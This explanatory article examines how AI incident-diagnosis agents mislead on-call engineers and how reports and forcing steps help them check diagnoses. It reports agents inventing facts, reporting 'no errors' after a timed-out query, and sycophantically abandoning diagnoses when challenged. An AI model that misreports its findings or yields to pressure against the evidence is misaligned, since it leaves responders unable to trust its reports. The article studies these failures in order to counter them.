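Tran and colleagues checked answers by hand because the usual automatic scores are a poor guide to whether a diagnosis is right. Some of these scores count the words or phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. For example, if the reference answer is "File uploads failed due to a load balancer configuration change", the wrong answer "File uploads failed due to a database error" shares six of its eight words, in the same order. The correct answer "Someone misconfigured the load balancer" shares only two of its five.

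In July 2022, a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, prevented Google Cloud and Google Workspace customers from attaching files to support cases for five and a half hours. One model attributed the failure to a problem with "the backend service, API, or database" and still scored well. Tran and colleagues explain that descriptions of causes often have the form "A due to B", where A is what users noticed and B is the cause. The incident summary already contains A, so a model can get much of the score by repeating it.

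Scores that compare meaning have the same weakness. On one of them, BERTScore, all eight models scored between 77 and just over 82 out of 100 on every company's reports. GPT-4.1 scored about 80 or more throughout, yet the annotators accepted only 27% of the causes they checked from it. Buyers and builders of diagnostic agents should therefore ask whether an accuracy figure comes from people comparing causes or software comparing texts.

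### How the errors appear to a responder

A responder usually sees the finished diagnosis but not the faulty reasoning behind it. The diagnosis may accurately describe a symptom without identifying the cause. When services call one another, retries and queues can make an affected service look worse than the source of the fault. In the payment example, slow payments make the checkout service repeat its requests, and the extra load reaches the database. "Database overload" then describes a real symptom, and every graph the agent cites will confirm it. Riddell and colleagues found that the models they tested made this mistake, blaming the component that shows the symptom, at similar rates.

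An invented cause is harder to recognise because it reads like a real one. Among the answers that Tran and colleagues checked by hand, 84 of the 276 wrong causes contained made-up facts, and GPT-4.1 made up facts more often than the other two models. An agent with tools can also report that it found no errors when its query timed out, and the responder may then rule out the service that caused the incident. For this reason, Ghosh and colleagues built Diviner to record failed queries separately from valid empty results.

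Other diagnoses are wrong because the agent stopped investigating too early. *Cloud-OpsBench* attributes most of the gap between right answers and complete evidence to this. Palcuie sees the same problem when he asks Claude what changed before an incident, and it reports a root cause after finding only three changes that might be responsible. Such a report looks decisive to the responder, but its main defect is that it includes no alternatives the agent tested and rejected.

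Riddell and colleagues measured how strongly such habits are associated with wrong answers. They had GPT-5 label 3,073 of the investigations for 16 kinds of reasoning failure, and two of the researchers checked 30 of these with very high agreement. The share of correct diagnoses was at least 15 percentage points lower when any one of four failures was present: fixing on one hypothesis too soon, going round in circles, choosing evidence arbitrarily, or keeping a belief that later evidence contradicted. These failures are warning signs rather than proven causes, because difficult faults may cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer. They show that an agent can anchor on an early theory just as a person can, and a responder who accepts that theory becomes anchored to it too.

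The hardest error to notice is the agent overlooking a dependency. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models focused on which services call each other and overlooked other links, such as which services run on the same machine. When they withheld the alerts about calls between services, accuracy often rose, by up to about six percentage points. In a real company, some dependencies are recorded only in people's memories. Palcuie warns that Claude does not know the history of a company's system, such as why its engineers never tested the fallback for a secondary database. If the responder doesn't know that history either, reading the diagnosis won't reveal what is missing.

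### A lost cache that looks like a surge in traffic

Palcuie's recurring cache failure is an example of correlation taken for cause. To see why the agent's mistake is so convincing, it helps to follow what happens inside Claude's servers:

1. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token it computes a "key" and a "value", two lists of numbers that it will need for every later token and that never change.
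2. The servers save these numbers in a key-value cache. Without it, they would have to process the whole text again for every new token, so the first token would go through the model a thousand times by the time the answer was a thousand tokens long.
3. Processing the prompt and filling the cache is called prefill, and it takes a lot of computing power. Once the cache is full, each further token is comparatively cheap.
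4. The cache can be gigabytes in size and breaks easily. When it does, the servers have to repeat the prefill for many prompts at once, and nobody has reserved capacity for that.
5. The requests that double on Palcuie's graph are prefill requests. Later they fall together with the errors.

Claude argues for adding servers because the current ones are short of capacity and have more work than before. Both observations are correct, but the lost cache caused the extra work and the errors, and customers may be sending no more requests than usual. Adding servers might absorb some of the load, which would make the diagnosis look right while the cache stayed broken.

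An engineer who had seen this outage before would suspect the cache, but to a newcomer the graph would seem to confirm the agent's diagnosis. Comparing prefill requests with the number of new customer requests should separate the two explanations, because only a real surge in traffic would raise both. Palcuie concedes that people also readily blame whatever release went out just before an outage, but he thinks engineers differ in that they remember the outages they misdiagnosed.

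### Cases where the agent was ahead of the engineers

In the New Year's Eve fraud, the same agent looked beyond an obvious first answer, the software fault. The faulty code had been live for weeks, but nobody had triggered it until that night, so Claude looked for what was different about the failing requests and then checked who was sending them. About 3,800 of the accounts in the suspicious batch had never sent a request. Someone had created the accounts at nine a minute, which Palcuie thinks may have been an attempt to stay below a limit.

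Both of Palcuie's incidents began with a coincidence in time. In the fraud case, Claude then investigated why the fault had appeared that night, and found the answer to each new question in the company's data warehouse. Palcuie had also given Claude written instructions on how a request travels through the system and where to find the data. In the cache case, a complete explanation could be read from the graph straight away, so nothing prompted further investigation. Palcuie treats the fraud finding as correct, though he does not say what the account-abuse team thought of it afterwards.

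Software companies have also published their own successes. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) describes an incident that the company's AI tool and its on-call engineers investigated in parallel. The tool identified the cause after eight minutes and the engineers after 28. The cause was an AI-written database query that had passed testing and human review but used up the available database connections in production. The tool attributed the fault to the right part of the product, with a reported confidence of 0.91.

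This is a single case that Grafana Labs, which sells the tool, chose for the post announcing its release. The confidence score of 0.91 would be informative only if Grafana Labs also showed how often the tool is right at that level of confidence. The post also does not say that customers got their service back any sooner. Meanwhile, the engineers were reverting releases and restarting servers independently of the tool.

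Meta has better evidence on speed. Among teams that had given Diviner their own procedures, incidents took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation when responders used it. Without such procedures, the reduction was between zero and 10%. Ghosh and colleagues caution that the teams and incidents may have differed in other ways, so Diviner may not account for the whole reduction. Still, an agent that misses the exact cause more than half the time may shorten outages, as long as responders can tell a useful lead from a wrong one.

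## Presenting a diagnosis so that it can be checked in minutes

Whether a responder can tell a useful lead from a wrong one depends partly on what the agent shows her. In the payment example, a new release fills a cache without limit, and the agent blames an overloaded database. It could present that diagnosis in at least four ways:

- *A bare conclusion*: "The payment database is overloaded."
- *A conclusion with reasons*: the same sentence, followed by "because the payment servers have run out of database connections".
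- *Evidence without a conclusion*: connections in use, memory on each server and the day's releases, with the unusual values highlighted.
- *Several ranked hypotheses*: database overload first and the new release second, with the evidence for and against each.

An on-call engineer can read a bare conclusion in seconds, but it gives her nothing to check. Displays that show more than the conclusion take longer to read, and the extra material does not always help. In one experiment with visual puzzles, giving people reasons made them more confident but not more accurate. The experiments on such displays studied nursing and puzzle-solving, not on-call work.

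### What nurses did with misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested how 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses responded to different displays. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. The screen always showed the patient's vital signs and lab results. Depending on the experimental condition, the AI added a percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations highlighting relevant data, both, or nothing.

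In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), researchers explain a study they published in *npj Digital Medicine* the same year. Participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when the AI's predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

A loss of more than 100% is possible because the score measures how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases. Suppose a nurse without AI rates emergencies three points higher, on average, than other patients. A 60% gain would widen that gap to 4.8 points. A 100% loss would close it, and a 120% loss would reverse it, so that she worried slightly more about the safe patients. The algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses handled easily on their own, so a misleading prediction could lead them to misjudge a case they would otherwise have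 got right.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that adding annotations to the AI's prediction made no significant difference. Performance fell sharply even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo believes overwhelmed any effect the annotations had.

Reed shows a graph from this study in his talk and concludes that outcomes are better when the AI supplies only the explanation. He is right about the worst cases. The researchers describe the effect of annotations alone as similar to that of predictions but "dampened", so annotations do less harm when the AI is misleading but also help less when it is correct. What Reed calls an "explanation" was a set of annotations that pointed to data without arguing for a conclusion, so the result favours showing evidence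 without a conclusion but does not support giving longer reasons.

Whether to hide the agent's conclusion depends on how often the agent misleads. Using the midpoint of each range, predictions helped by about 60% at best and hurt by about 108% at worst. If every prediction were one or the other, predictions would help on average only if at least 64% of them were right. If annotations reduced the gains and losses in the same proportion, they would have the same break-even point. They would then be the better choice when the agent is right less often than that, or when the harm from one bad action far outweighs the benefit of several good leads. This is only a rough guide, because most predictions fall between the extremes and rating a patient differs from choosing among causes.

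### When an explanation makes checking easier

Explanations can reduce overreliance if they save people work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, with 731 online participants and a set of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route, as a highlighted line or as written directions such as "left, up, right". When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

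In the small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference compared with the suggestion alone. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance. Written directions did not reduce overreliance at any size, presumably because tracing them through the maze takes nearly as much effort as solving it. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, participants accepted none of the wrong suggestions, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

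Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and that many earlier AI explanations failed because they did not make checking easier. The same trade-off applies during an incident. If a wrong fix wastes an hour, a fully reliable check that takes ten minutes saves time on average only when the agent is wrong in more than one incident in six. Cutting the check to two minutes lowers that threshold to one in thirty.

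The mazes suited explanations unusually well, however, because every wrong route had a flaw that anyone could see. A wrong diagnosis of "database overload" may have no such flaw, since every graph cited for it can be genuine. A 2024 paper whose title begins "You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer", listed in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), reports the opposite pattern to the mazes: explanations based on features of the case reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. The two results are compatible if a problem can be hard to solve without its answer being hard to check. A large maze is hard to solve, for example, but a line through a wall is easy to spot. When checking takes the same knowledge as solving, the people who most need an explanation get the least help from it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also cautions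 against generalising the account based on the effort of checking to all work with AI.

Later experiments on other tasks also suggest that an explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27 people solved visual puzzles with 37.0% accuracy alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Only the explanation raised their confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. In a second study of such puzzles, people who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, while people who saw probabilities for each option corrected 37.5%. That difference fell just short of statistical significance.

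Explanations did much better on written logic questions from a law-school admission test. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten questions each and fixed the AI's accuracy at 60%:

| What participants saw | Agreed with correct AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
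| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

A likely reason for the contrast is that a reader can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but has to translate a description of a visual pattern back into the picture. Even with the best display, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

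The nursing study is harder to explain by the effort that checking takes. The participants had the patient's data in front of them, and Morey, Rayo and Woods found no sign that they were lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. The predictions seemed to change how they thought about the patient. The annotations may not have made the prediction easier to test, since a nurse still had to judge the whole case. Or a prominent conclusion may anchor people however easy it is to check. Evidence that bears directly on the claim would address the first possibility, and making the claim less prominent would address the second. A team can do both with little effort, for instance by displaying the conclusion no more prominently than the strongest fact against it.

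### Figures that a responder can reproduce

Log-Insight, a diagnostic system at Huawei, prints the numbers behind its conclusions. A half-hour incident there can produce over two million log lines, far more than the system's language model can process (Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues, *Log-Insight*, 2026). Conventional software therefore samples the logs, sorts them into errors and successes, and looks for values that are unusually common among the errors. The language model receives only the ranked results and writes the report.

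The software flags a value when it meets two conditions:

share of error logs > 1%

share of error logs / (share of success logs + a small constant) > 3

For each flagged value, the report's evidence section lists the field, the percentages of error logs and success logs that contain the value, and the ratio between them, which includes a small constant to prevent division by zero. In one entry, the server address 10.140.111.13 appears in 15.3% of error logs and 0.0% of success logs. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues say an engineer can verify these numbers in the log database in under 30 seconds.

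The second share, the one among successes, is essential. A popular version of an app that appears in 60% of errors is unremarkable if it also appears in 60% of successes. The server at 10.140.111.13 is more suspicious because none of the sampled successes came from it. But 84.7% of the error logs came from elsewhere, so a fault confined to that server could explain only a minority of them.

The figures also don't prove that the server has a fault. It may handle only the type of request that is failing, or it may have received a faulty release before the others did. It may also write a log entry only when something goes wrong, so it would never appear among the successes. Each explanation would produce the same 15.3% and 0.0%, but replacing the server would help only if the server itself were broken.

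Log-Insight's percentages are shares of sampled log entries rather than customers' requests, and one failed request may write many entries. Because the system deliberately collects rare types of error so that common messages do not crowd them out, the 15.3% may differ from the server's share of all errors. A share of 0.0% can also arise by chance when the sample is small. If a value occurs in 1% of all success logs, a sample of 200 will miss it about 13% of the time. Printing the number of entries behind each percentage would make the evidence section more useful.

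The threshold also excludes any value that appears in more than a third of success logs, because the value cannot appear in more than 100% of error logs and so its ratio can never reach three. The threshold would therefore miss a faulty release that runs on half the servers and fails only some of the time. Comparing the failure rate with and without the release would reveal the fault, but this requires counts from all traffic or from a representative sample.

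In the same incident, the software also flagged an app version that appeared in 26.5% of error logs and no success logs. The model's summary described this version as "responsible for 26.5% of errors", although the logs showed only an association. Even if no log entry contained both the version and the suspicious address, the two would appear in only 41.8% of the error logs, leaving at least 58% unexplained. A responder can work this out from the percentages but would probably miss it if shown only the summary.

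Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues report that operators consistently named the ability to verify the evidence as their main reason for adopting the system. The system's developers gathered this feedback informally, and it does not show that engineers who see the figures reject more wrong diagnoses. The method also suits only some incidents, because one that slows a service without causing errors may leave no such pattern.

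### One hypothesis or several

Google's Incident Hypothesis shows the engineer a single lead, while Log-Insight shows a ranked list. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues ran their system ten times on each of 11 past incidents. The correct cause was among the first three hypotheses in over 90% of runs, but in four of the incidents its rank varied between first and third across runs. A display limited to the top hypothesis would sometimes have hidden the correct cause, and running the system again could have changed which hypothesis the engineer saw.

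The researchers attribute many of the lower rankings to the language model. The software had found the right signal and passed it on, but the model gave more weight to a more interesting explanation. An evidence section can help the responder notice this, because it puts the strongest figure beside a summary that barely mentions it. Huawei is testing two remedies. One makes the model link each claim to its evidence before it writes any prose, and the other uses a second model to check that the ranking follows the statistics.

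A longer list of hypotheses takes longer to check, and its benefit varies. In the tests by Riddell and colleagues, allowing three guesses instead of one raised the best model's success by only about five percentage points. Two or three hypotheses are probably enough at 3 a.m., if the report gives the evidence against each. Without that evidence, the responder has to choose by rank, and the list works much like a single conclusion. Neither the nursing study nor the experiments by Cohen and colleagues tested ranked hypotheses with counter-evidence, so the argument for them depends on reasoning and on how often the right cause is ranked second or third.

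### Confidence that matches accuracy

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right, so about 80% of the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 clinicians raised the concern that AI can sound sure when it is wrong. One surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistake is usually detectable, partly from the uncertainty in their voice, whereas an AI may give a wrong answer with confidence. The interviews did not measure how often this happens.

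A team can test its own agent by comparing the agent's stated confidence with how often reviewers later find its diagnoses correct. If the agent has given 20 diagnoses at 90% confidence, about 18 should be right. If only 14 are, the agent is almost certainly overconfident, because a calibrated agent would get 14 or fewer right only about 1% of the time. Smaller discrepancies take many more incidents to detect, and a change of model can make the old record obsolete.

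To decide which diagnoses to doubt, a responder needs a confidence figure that is high when the agent is right and low when it is wrong. Calibration alone does not ensure this. An agent that is right 45% of the time and always states 45% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong diagnoses all have the same figure.

The engineer also has to use the AI's probabilities, and people often do so poorly. In the second puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, participants who saw the probabilities answered 60.5% of the puzzles correctly. The researchers then applied a simple rule to the same answers, accepting the AI's answer when its top option was much more probable than the next and otherwise keeping the person's. The rule scored 69.5%, so participants had not fully used the information in the probabilities. It may do less well on new puzzles, because the researchers devised the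 comparison afterwards. On the logic questions, people who saw probabilities corrected somewhat more errors than people who saw only the answer, but they also followed fewer correct answers and were no more accurate overall.

The probabilities in the puzzle study came from a specialised model that scored every option. A percentage in an incident report may be just text that a language model wrote. Until a team has tested these percentages against real incidents, it is more honest to give a track record, such as "The leading hypothesis was right in 23 of the last 40 reviewed incidents."

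### Separating observations, inferences and gaps

A report is easier to check when the reader can tell observations from inferences, so it should label its inferences and link each observation to the query behind it. "Connections reached their limit at 02:09" is an observation, which the responder can check by repeating the query. "The database is overloaded" is an inference, which she can test only by asking what else would have produced the same observation. A single phrase can turn an observation into an inference, as "responsible for" does in Log-Insight.

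The diagnosis should also show what the agent does not know. Palcuie's team tells Claude to insert a "todo" for a human wherever it is uncertain while drafting a postmortem. The document is not official until people have resolved every todo. Palcuie says the model can recognise its own uncertainty, though imperfectly. He wants the gaps closed partly because his team later gives its postmortems back to Claude to help plan future work, and unreviewed errors would spread.

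Palcuie describes the rule only for postmortems, but it would suit a live diagnosis if the agent also separated gaps that could change the mitigation from those that can wait for the review. The responder needs this separation because she cannot resolve every gap before she acts. For example, she should check whether releases differ in their failure rates before choosing a mitigation, but she can find out later why nobody caught the bug in testing.

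Requiring the agent to leave a "todo" where it is unsure cannot catch an error that it is sure about. In Palcuie's cache incidents, Claude called the problem a shortage of capacity every time, and a model that confident may not leave a "todo". Ordinary software should therefore add one automatically when a query times out or a data source is unavailable, regardless of the model's confidence.

### What the agent should do when challenged

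If a responder challenges the diagnosis, the agent's reply is useful only if it depends on the evidence. Language models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, a tendency called sycophancy. Reed describes telling an AI that it is wrong, only for it to agree and then make an even worse suggestion. When he is wrong in a discussion with a colleague, by contrast, he feels a little bad and wants to talk more about the data that the colleague had right.

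An agent that withdraws its diagnosis too easily when challenged deprives the responder of a check. Suppose an agent is right half the time and, when challenged, withdraws 90% of its wrong diagnoses but also 60% of its right ones. A withdrawal then raises the chance that the diagnosis was wrong only from 50% to 60%. The responder may still take it as confirmation of her doubts, and if she has suggested another cause, the agent's agreement may make her more confident in that cause. Pathologists in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues became more confident when the AI agreed with them, though that AI had at least reached its estimate independently.

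Models sometimes keep a belief that later evidence contradicts. When a responder asks "Are you sure it's the database?", the agent should name the observation that supports the diagnosis and the one that would refute it. If the responder adds a fact, such as "the database is nearly idle", the agent should say which inference that fact undermines. If no other cause has enough support, the agent should say that the cause is unknown. A replacement cause should meet the same standard of evidence as the first, or the responder will have to start checking again from nothing.

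Teams can test this before they rely on an agent by replaying past incidents, challenging right and wrong diagnoses in the same words, and comparing how often the agent withdraws each. They should also record what it offers instead, because it may drop one wrong cause only to invent another.

### The same wrong diagnosis, written twice

Suppose the payment service runs on 20 servers, each with its own set of connections to a shared database. At 22:40, the faulty release, version 7.3, went out to 12 of them. At 02:14, the responder's phone wakes her. The agent has reached the wrong conclusion and writes:

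> Root cause identified: the payment database is overloaded. At 02:09 payment servers ran out of database connections, and 8% of payments began to fail. Database queries are 40% above last week's level, which confirms the overload. Nobody has changed the database in the past week. Switch to the standby database immediately. Confidence: 95%.

An agent with the same data and the same wrong favourite could instead write:

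> *Impact (observed):* 8% of payments have failed since 02:09. The usual rate is 0.2%.
>
> *Hypothesis 1 (inferred):* The payment database is overloaded.
> - For: 12 of 20 payment servers have no free database connections. Query volume is 40% above last week's level.
> - Against: The database is using 35% of its processing power, and queries take 4 milliseconds, as they did last week. The other eight servers use the same database and have free connections.
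>
> *Hypothesis 2 (inferred):* Version 7.3 of the payment service, released at 22:40, is faulty.
> - For: Memory use has climbed on several servers since the release.
> - Against: Failures began three and a half hours after the release.
>
> *To check before acting:*
> - whether failure rates differ with and without version 7.3 (my query timed out)
> - whether customers are making more payments or servers are repeating failed ones
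>
> *Track record:* My first hypothesis was right in 23 of the last 40 reviewed incidents.

The facts in the first version are all correct. But repeated payment attempts could also have caused the extra queries, so the queries do not confirm an overload. "Nobody has changed the database" draws attention away from the change to the payment service. The responder would have to start her own investigation to discover any of this.

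The second version takes about a minute to read. It still ranks the wrong cause first, but it shows that the database has plenty of spare capacity and names the missing comparison. She runs the query again and finds that version 7.3 handled 97% of failed payments and 57% of successful ones. That is a ratio of 1.7, which Log-Insight's rule would not flag. But if the 12 servers handle 60% of the traffic, about 13% of payments fail with the new version and only 0.6% without it. Those servers could share some other fault, so the figures don't prove that the release is to blame, but they give her a good reason not to interrupt payments again by switching databases.

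## Getting responders to test a diagnosis before accepting it

A good report can list the missing comparison, but the responder still has to run the query, and at 2 a.m. she may stop after reading the leading hypothesis. Teams can guard against this with *cognitive forcing*, steps that interrupt quick agreement and make a person think the case through. Medicine and aviation used such steps long before AI, including checklists and the "diagnostic time-out", a deliberate pause before a doctor settles on a diagnosis.

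Four steps that force responders to think before accepting a diagnosis suit incident response: writing down a first theory before opening the AI report, waiting briefly to see its conclusion, looking for one observation that would prove the diagnosis wrong, and asking a colleague who has not seen the report. Researchers have tested the first two steps, though on puzzles and pictures of meals rather than on incidents. The case for the other two rests mostly on reasoning.

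### What forcing steps do to overreliance

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after choosing their own answer, waiting through a 30-second message that the AI was processing the image, or clicking a button.

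When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants who saw its advice at once followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With a forcing step, the figures were 48% and 27%. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly. People without any AI found the right ingredient in 49% of these cases, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

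Across all the questions, forcing made no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%). The AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions, so these averages imply that people with a forcing step did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% against 72%. Vasconcelos and colleagues also say the experiment showed that forcing reduces reliance on correct advice. A forcing step is therefore worth having when acting on a wrong diagnosis does much more harm than hesitating over a right one, which is often true in an outage.

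The experiment provides weaker evidence than the paper's abstract suggests for its other well-known finding, that users dislike such steps. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale. They rated their trust in the system and their willingness to use it frequently only slightly lower, and those differences were not significant. But they used each design for only one block of 13 questions, and an engineer who gets the same prompt with every page for a year may grow to hate it.

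Later experiments tested variations of the idea, with mixed results. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations, which left them to work out the rest, reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. *Engaging with AI* (2025) studied diabetes management decisions and found that asking users for feedback, or having the AI question them, encouraged reflection but may have lowered their performance.

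### Advice before and after a person's own answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) came closer to on-call conditions by putting participants under time pressure. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens, each with its own symptoms and rules. Under one alien's rules, brain fog leads to low blood pressure, and an alien with migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure can take tranquilizers. The best medicine was the one that accounted for the most symptoms.

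The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, an acceptable but inferior one in 20%, and a wrong one in 20%. It gave an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, as its reason. One group saw this advice along with the puzzle. A second group answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third group got a random mix of puzzles in these two formats and puzzles without AI, and a smaller group never had AI. Participants under time pressure saw one timer for the whole session and another for the recommended 60 seconds per alien, which they could exceed.

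In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with the clocks on in every other block. Overreliance on advice shown with the question was 51% without the clocks and 56% with them, which was not a significant difference. However, people who had once worked against the clock stayed fast after it disappeared, and this blurred the comparison. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with or without clocks throughout:

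| Condition | Overreliance | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clock, advice first | 41% | 76 | 0.77 |
| No clock, own answer first | 36% | 79 | 0.79 |
| Clock, advice first | 59% | 41 | 0.74 |
| Clock, own answer first | 44% | 55 | 0.76 |

Overreliance here is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that participants adopted, and an inferior medicine earned half a point for accuracy. The researchers had predicted that time pressure would change how people used the different formats and, in particular, increase overreliance on advice shown first. Both predictions held in the second experiment. Answering before seeing the advice made no significant difference without time pressure, but under time pressure it cut overreliance by 15 percentage points and took 14 seconds longer.

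Accuracy hardly changed. The AI gave poor advice in only 40% of cases, so a 15-point drop in overreliance affects about 6% of all answers. A person who rejects a bad recommendation may also still choose a wrong answer.

The researchers also predicted that people would overrely more on advice they received only some of the time. This was true only when there was no time pressure. They expected overreliance to be a stable habit too, and in both experiments a person's behaviour in the first half of the session predicted their behaviour in the second.

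To study overreliance, the researchers divided participants into a more and a less overreliant half. The less overreliant half did better with AI than either unaided people or the AI alone, while the more overreliant half never beat both. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering before seeing the AI's answer raised the overreliers' accuracy from 55% to 70%. It slowed the others without improving their accuracy. The paper also reports that overreliers answered faster, but the correlation it gives, −0.04, is far too weak to be statistically significant with about 140 participants.

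Asking everyone for a first theory, and keeping the request short, is simpler than giving the extra step only to engineers who need it. The gain on hard puzzles is only tentative evidence for targeting, because it comes from an exploratory analysis of the group with mixed formats. Splitting a team at the median also labels half of it overreliant, however careful its members are, and personality questionnaires did not reliably identify the overreliers.

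The alien puzzles differ from outages in ways that could make the effect of a forcing step larger or smaller in a real incident. Participants had all the information on the screen, whereas an engineer has to find it. The puzzles were also new to participants, so they may already have been thinking hard, which would leave less for a forcing step to add.

### A first theory and a short wait

For on-call work, own-answer-first means the agent's conclusion stays closed until the responder types one line in the incident channel. She names the part of the system she suspects and gives her reason, such as "A release, because failures started all at once." If she has no theory, she says so and names the graph she will open first. Then she opens the agent's report and notes whether it matches what she wrote. This takes perhaps 30 seconds.

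Responders must be allowed to enter "no idea yet." *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. If a responder writes "no idea" at 02:15 and is certain at 02:20 after reading the agent's report, she can see that her certainty came from the report. When her theory matches the agent's, both may rest on the same alert, so the match is weaker support than agreement between two independent investigations.

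Asking responders to write down their own guess before they see the machine's diagnosis becomes less useful when they type "database?" every time, or when a phone notification shows them the diagnosis first. The team can leave the diagnosis out of the notification. Identical entries in ten consecutive incidents suggest that responders are no longer thinking about their guesses.

Delaying the diagnosis requires less of the responder. The screen shows the alert and raw graphs immediately, then the diagnosis 30 seconds later. Software can easily enforce the delay, but it can't stop her from spending it in another window. If the "processing" message were fake, as it was in the meal experiment, engineers would also soon find out and might then trust the tool less for the wrong reason. I'd rather not add an artificial delay where the agent already needs several minutes.

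### Whether responders have the time

The alien experiment gives some support to engineers who say they cannot spare even these seconds. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing the advice first strikes a better balance between speed and accuracy under time pressure, since people were faster and about equally accurate. But participants lost one point for a mistake, while a needless switch to a standby database can interrupt payments for everyone.

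Suppose that writing a first theory takes 30 seconds and prevents 15 of every 100 wrong diagnoses from leading to a wrong fix, which is the effect on overreliance in the puzzles. If a wrong fix wastes an hour, a rough calculation is that the step saves nine minutes on average for every wrong diagnosis, so it saves time overall if the agent is wrong in more than one incident in 18. The true threshold is higher because people will also hesitate over some correct diagnoses, but current agents are wrong far more often than that.

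Writing down her own theory first may not delay the responder. If the agent starts when the page arrives, as Palcuie recommends, she can type her line on her phone while it investigates. Meta's agent took a median of seven minutes to produce its first useful hypothesis, so in many incidents she would be waiting for the report anyway. If the agent started before the page and has already finished, writing the theory delays her by 30 seconds. A theory based only on the alert will be thin, but it still records what she thought before the machine influenced her.

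This reply does not apply to the refuting observation or the colleague, because the responder cannot test the report until she has it. She can sometimes gain time for these checks by first applying a standard mitigation, such as moving traffic away from the failing region. Reed wants teams to practise such ways of gaining time so that they are ready to use them in an incident.

### One observation that would prove the diagnosis wrong

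The responder completes two sentences before she runs any query: "If this diagnosis is right, I should see…" and "If I see … instead, I won't do what it recommends." For Palcuie's recurring cache failure, she might write that she won't add servers if the number of new customer requests is flat. She then checks the data. If it is at hand, this takes one to three minutes.

A useful test looks for an observation that a rival cause would probably not produce. Suppose the agent is right half the time, and a correct diagnosis passes the test in 95% of cases. If wrong diagnoses also pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the agent is right from 50% to only 51%. Confirming that errors are high is similarly uninformative, because errors would be high under any diagnosis. If wrong diagnoses pass only 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability to 83%, and a failure lowers it to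 about 6%.

The responder should first write down what would change her mind, because a diagnosis can steer what people notice. *Do as AI say*, a study of physicians, suggests that receiving a diagnosis may have directed their attention to features that fit it. According to *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Having written down what would change her mind, the responder will find it harder to explain away a result that contradicts the diagnosis.

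This step also addresses a weakness of the usual forcing designs. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that these designs still explain only the machine's choice and give no help with the other options. To find a useful test, the responder has to think of at least one other cause.

Direct evidence for this step is lacking, and the nearest experiment is discouraging. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and another had to imagine a key step changing or failing. The group that imagined a change or failure accepted flawed work most often, and the assumptions group least often. The difference between these two groups was significant,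 but neither differed significantly from people who got no prompt. After statistical adjustment for individual differences and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging the work correctly than people without a prompt, which contradicts the paper's headline claim.

Querying a running system can return an unwelcome answer, unlike imagining that a plan might fail. The experiment is therefore a warning against prompts that ask only for reflection. The same problem arises on call when the responder writes the two sentences but never runs the query, picks a test that the diagnosis is bound to pass, or lets the agent choose the test and interpret the result. The agent can write and run the query, but the responder should choose the test and read the numbers herself.

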